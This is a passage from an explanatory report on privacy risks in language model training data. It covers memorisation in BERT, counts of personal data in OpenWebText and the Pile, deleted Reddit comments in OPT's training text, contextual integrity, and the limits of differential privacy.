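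Both results concern models other than the original BERT, which was trained on novels and Wikipedia. The first study used the original BERT as a comparison that could not have memorised the notes, and the second used it as an alternative reference model (AUC 0.883). The studies show that a masked model can retain detectable traces of its training text even when simple extraction fails. The original BERT could therefore have stored some of the email addresses that novelists included in their books, particularly books with several copies in the corpus. Testing this would require a reference model trained on other self-published novels.

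### Personal data in OpenWebText and the Pile

Elazar and colleagues estimated how much personal data each corpus contains by searching for strings formatted like email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses. They checked up to 100 matches of each kind per corpus by hand, then reduced the totals to allow for false matches.

| Type of data | OpenWebText | Per million tokens | The Pile | Per million tokens |
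|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 364,000 | 47 | 19.9 million | 70 |
| Telephone numbers | 533,000 | 69 | 38.0 million | 133 |
| IP addresses | 70,000 | 9 | 4.1 million | 14 |

The corrections were large for the Pile, where only 43% of the apparent email addresses were genuine. Many of the others were fragments of code or markup. The totals also count repeated copies, which are common in the Pile, and include details of companies and government offices. But the search for telephone numbers used a North American format and would miss many numbers from elsewhere. The team did not estimate how many genuine items it missed.

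These figures give a rough idea of GPT-2's exposure, because OpenWebText was built to imitate that model's training text. They are a poor guide to OPT's, because Meta used only some parts of the Pile and added other sources. One of those sources, the Pushshift archive of Reddit comments, was not among the ten corpora in the study.

Counting the personal information in a corpus also doesn't measure how much of it a model can reproduce. The GPT-2 extraction study, for instance, recovered only a few dozen passages with contact details, though from a small sample. Personal information often has no fixed format, so a search for patterns such as telephone numbers would miss a comment about someone's divorce.

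### Reddit comments and deleted posts

This limitation matters particularly for OPT because much of its training text was Reddit conversation. Reddit users normally write under pseudonyms, so their comments may contain few real names, but a pseudonym offers limited protection. Suppose Ana mentions her town in one comment, her job in another and an illness in a third. Each detail fits many people, but together they may identify her to a neighbour or colleague. If a model reproduces one of her comments word for word, someone may also find her account by searching for the wording.

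Removing usernames from the training text would therefore not make it anonymous. It would also make a privacy audit harder, because a researcher could no longer group comments by author to see what they reveal together.

Deleting a Reddit comment after the Pushshift project has archived it does not remove it from copies of the archive that others have already downloaded. A model trained on such a copy may then reproduce the deleted comment. Brown and colleagues note more generally that a model trained on an earlier version of a page can act as an archive of it. Nobody can remove the comment from copies of OPT that people have already downloaded.

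Other people's comments also make deletion harder. Brown and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells Bob about her divorce. Deleting all of Alice's messages leaves Bob's question about custody of her children and his message to Charlie about the divorce. Reddit replies often quote or answer an earlier comment in the same way. Meta selected the longest chain of replies from each thread, which would tend to keep such exchanges together.

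None of this shows how many deleted comments OPT was trained on or can reproduce. Measuring that would require comparing Meta's selection with a later copy of Reddit to find the deleted comments, then prompting the model with their opening words. If the model completed a comment correctly, the checks above would still be necessary, since the comment might survive in a quotation or on another site.

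### Whether public text can be private

Brown and colleagues argue that an author may not have intended a text for every use, even if anyone can read it. They rely on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits its original context. Whether it does depends on the person the information concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions under which the sender shared it. Changing any of these can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation.

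In one example from the text recovered from GPT-2, a software developer had put a name, address and telephone number on the code-sharing site GitHub as contact information. People who wanted to discuss the code could reasonably use these details, but a language model that produces them in an unrelated conversation gives them to people with no such reason to have them. In other cases, the person never chose to publish the information, as when someone else posts their address to encourage harassment.

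Information can also be private even if it is repeated often. More than 300 journalists discussed the leaked financial documents known as the Panama Papers for about a year before publishing anything. The subject would have appeared in many messages, but it was still secret. Removing duplicate messages would not have done much to protect it, because the messages used different words.

The same difficulty affects differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can influence a trained model. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models, a training procedure A must satisfy:

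Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, one record can make an outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely. But if 20 records contain the same secret, their combined limit is e^(20 × 0.1), or about 7.4 times. The protection weakens as more people mention the secret, even if it is just as sensitive. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use, though they accept that such text is hard to identify.

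The argument for treating public text as lower risk is that a model adds little to the existing exposure. Biderman and colleagues say that the Pile doesn't make any confidential data newly accessible, because all of its data was already widely available on the internet. If a telephone number is easy to find with a search engine, extracting it from GPT-2 takes more work and is less reliable. Membership inference also reveals less about public pages than about hospital notes. An attacker who finds out that GPT-2 was trained on a public web page learns almost nothing new about the person named there.

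This argument is good when the text is a Wikipedia article or a company's telephone number. It is weaker for text that was available only briefly or was hard to find, because a model may keep it accessible or show it to people who were not looking for it. The argument also does not address consent. Biderman and colleagues report that nobody notified the people whose data is in the Pile or gave them a way to withdraw, and they expect the collection to include sensitive information. For a deleted Reddit comment, the argument can even support the opposite conclusion, since the model may be one of the few places where a stranger could still find it.
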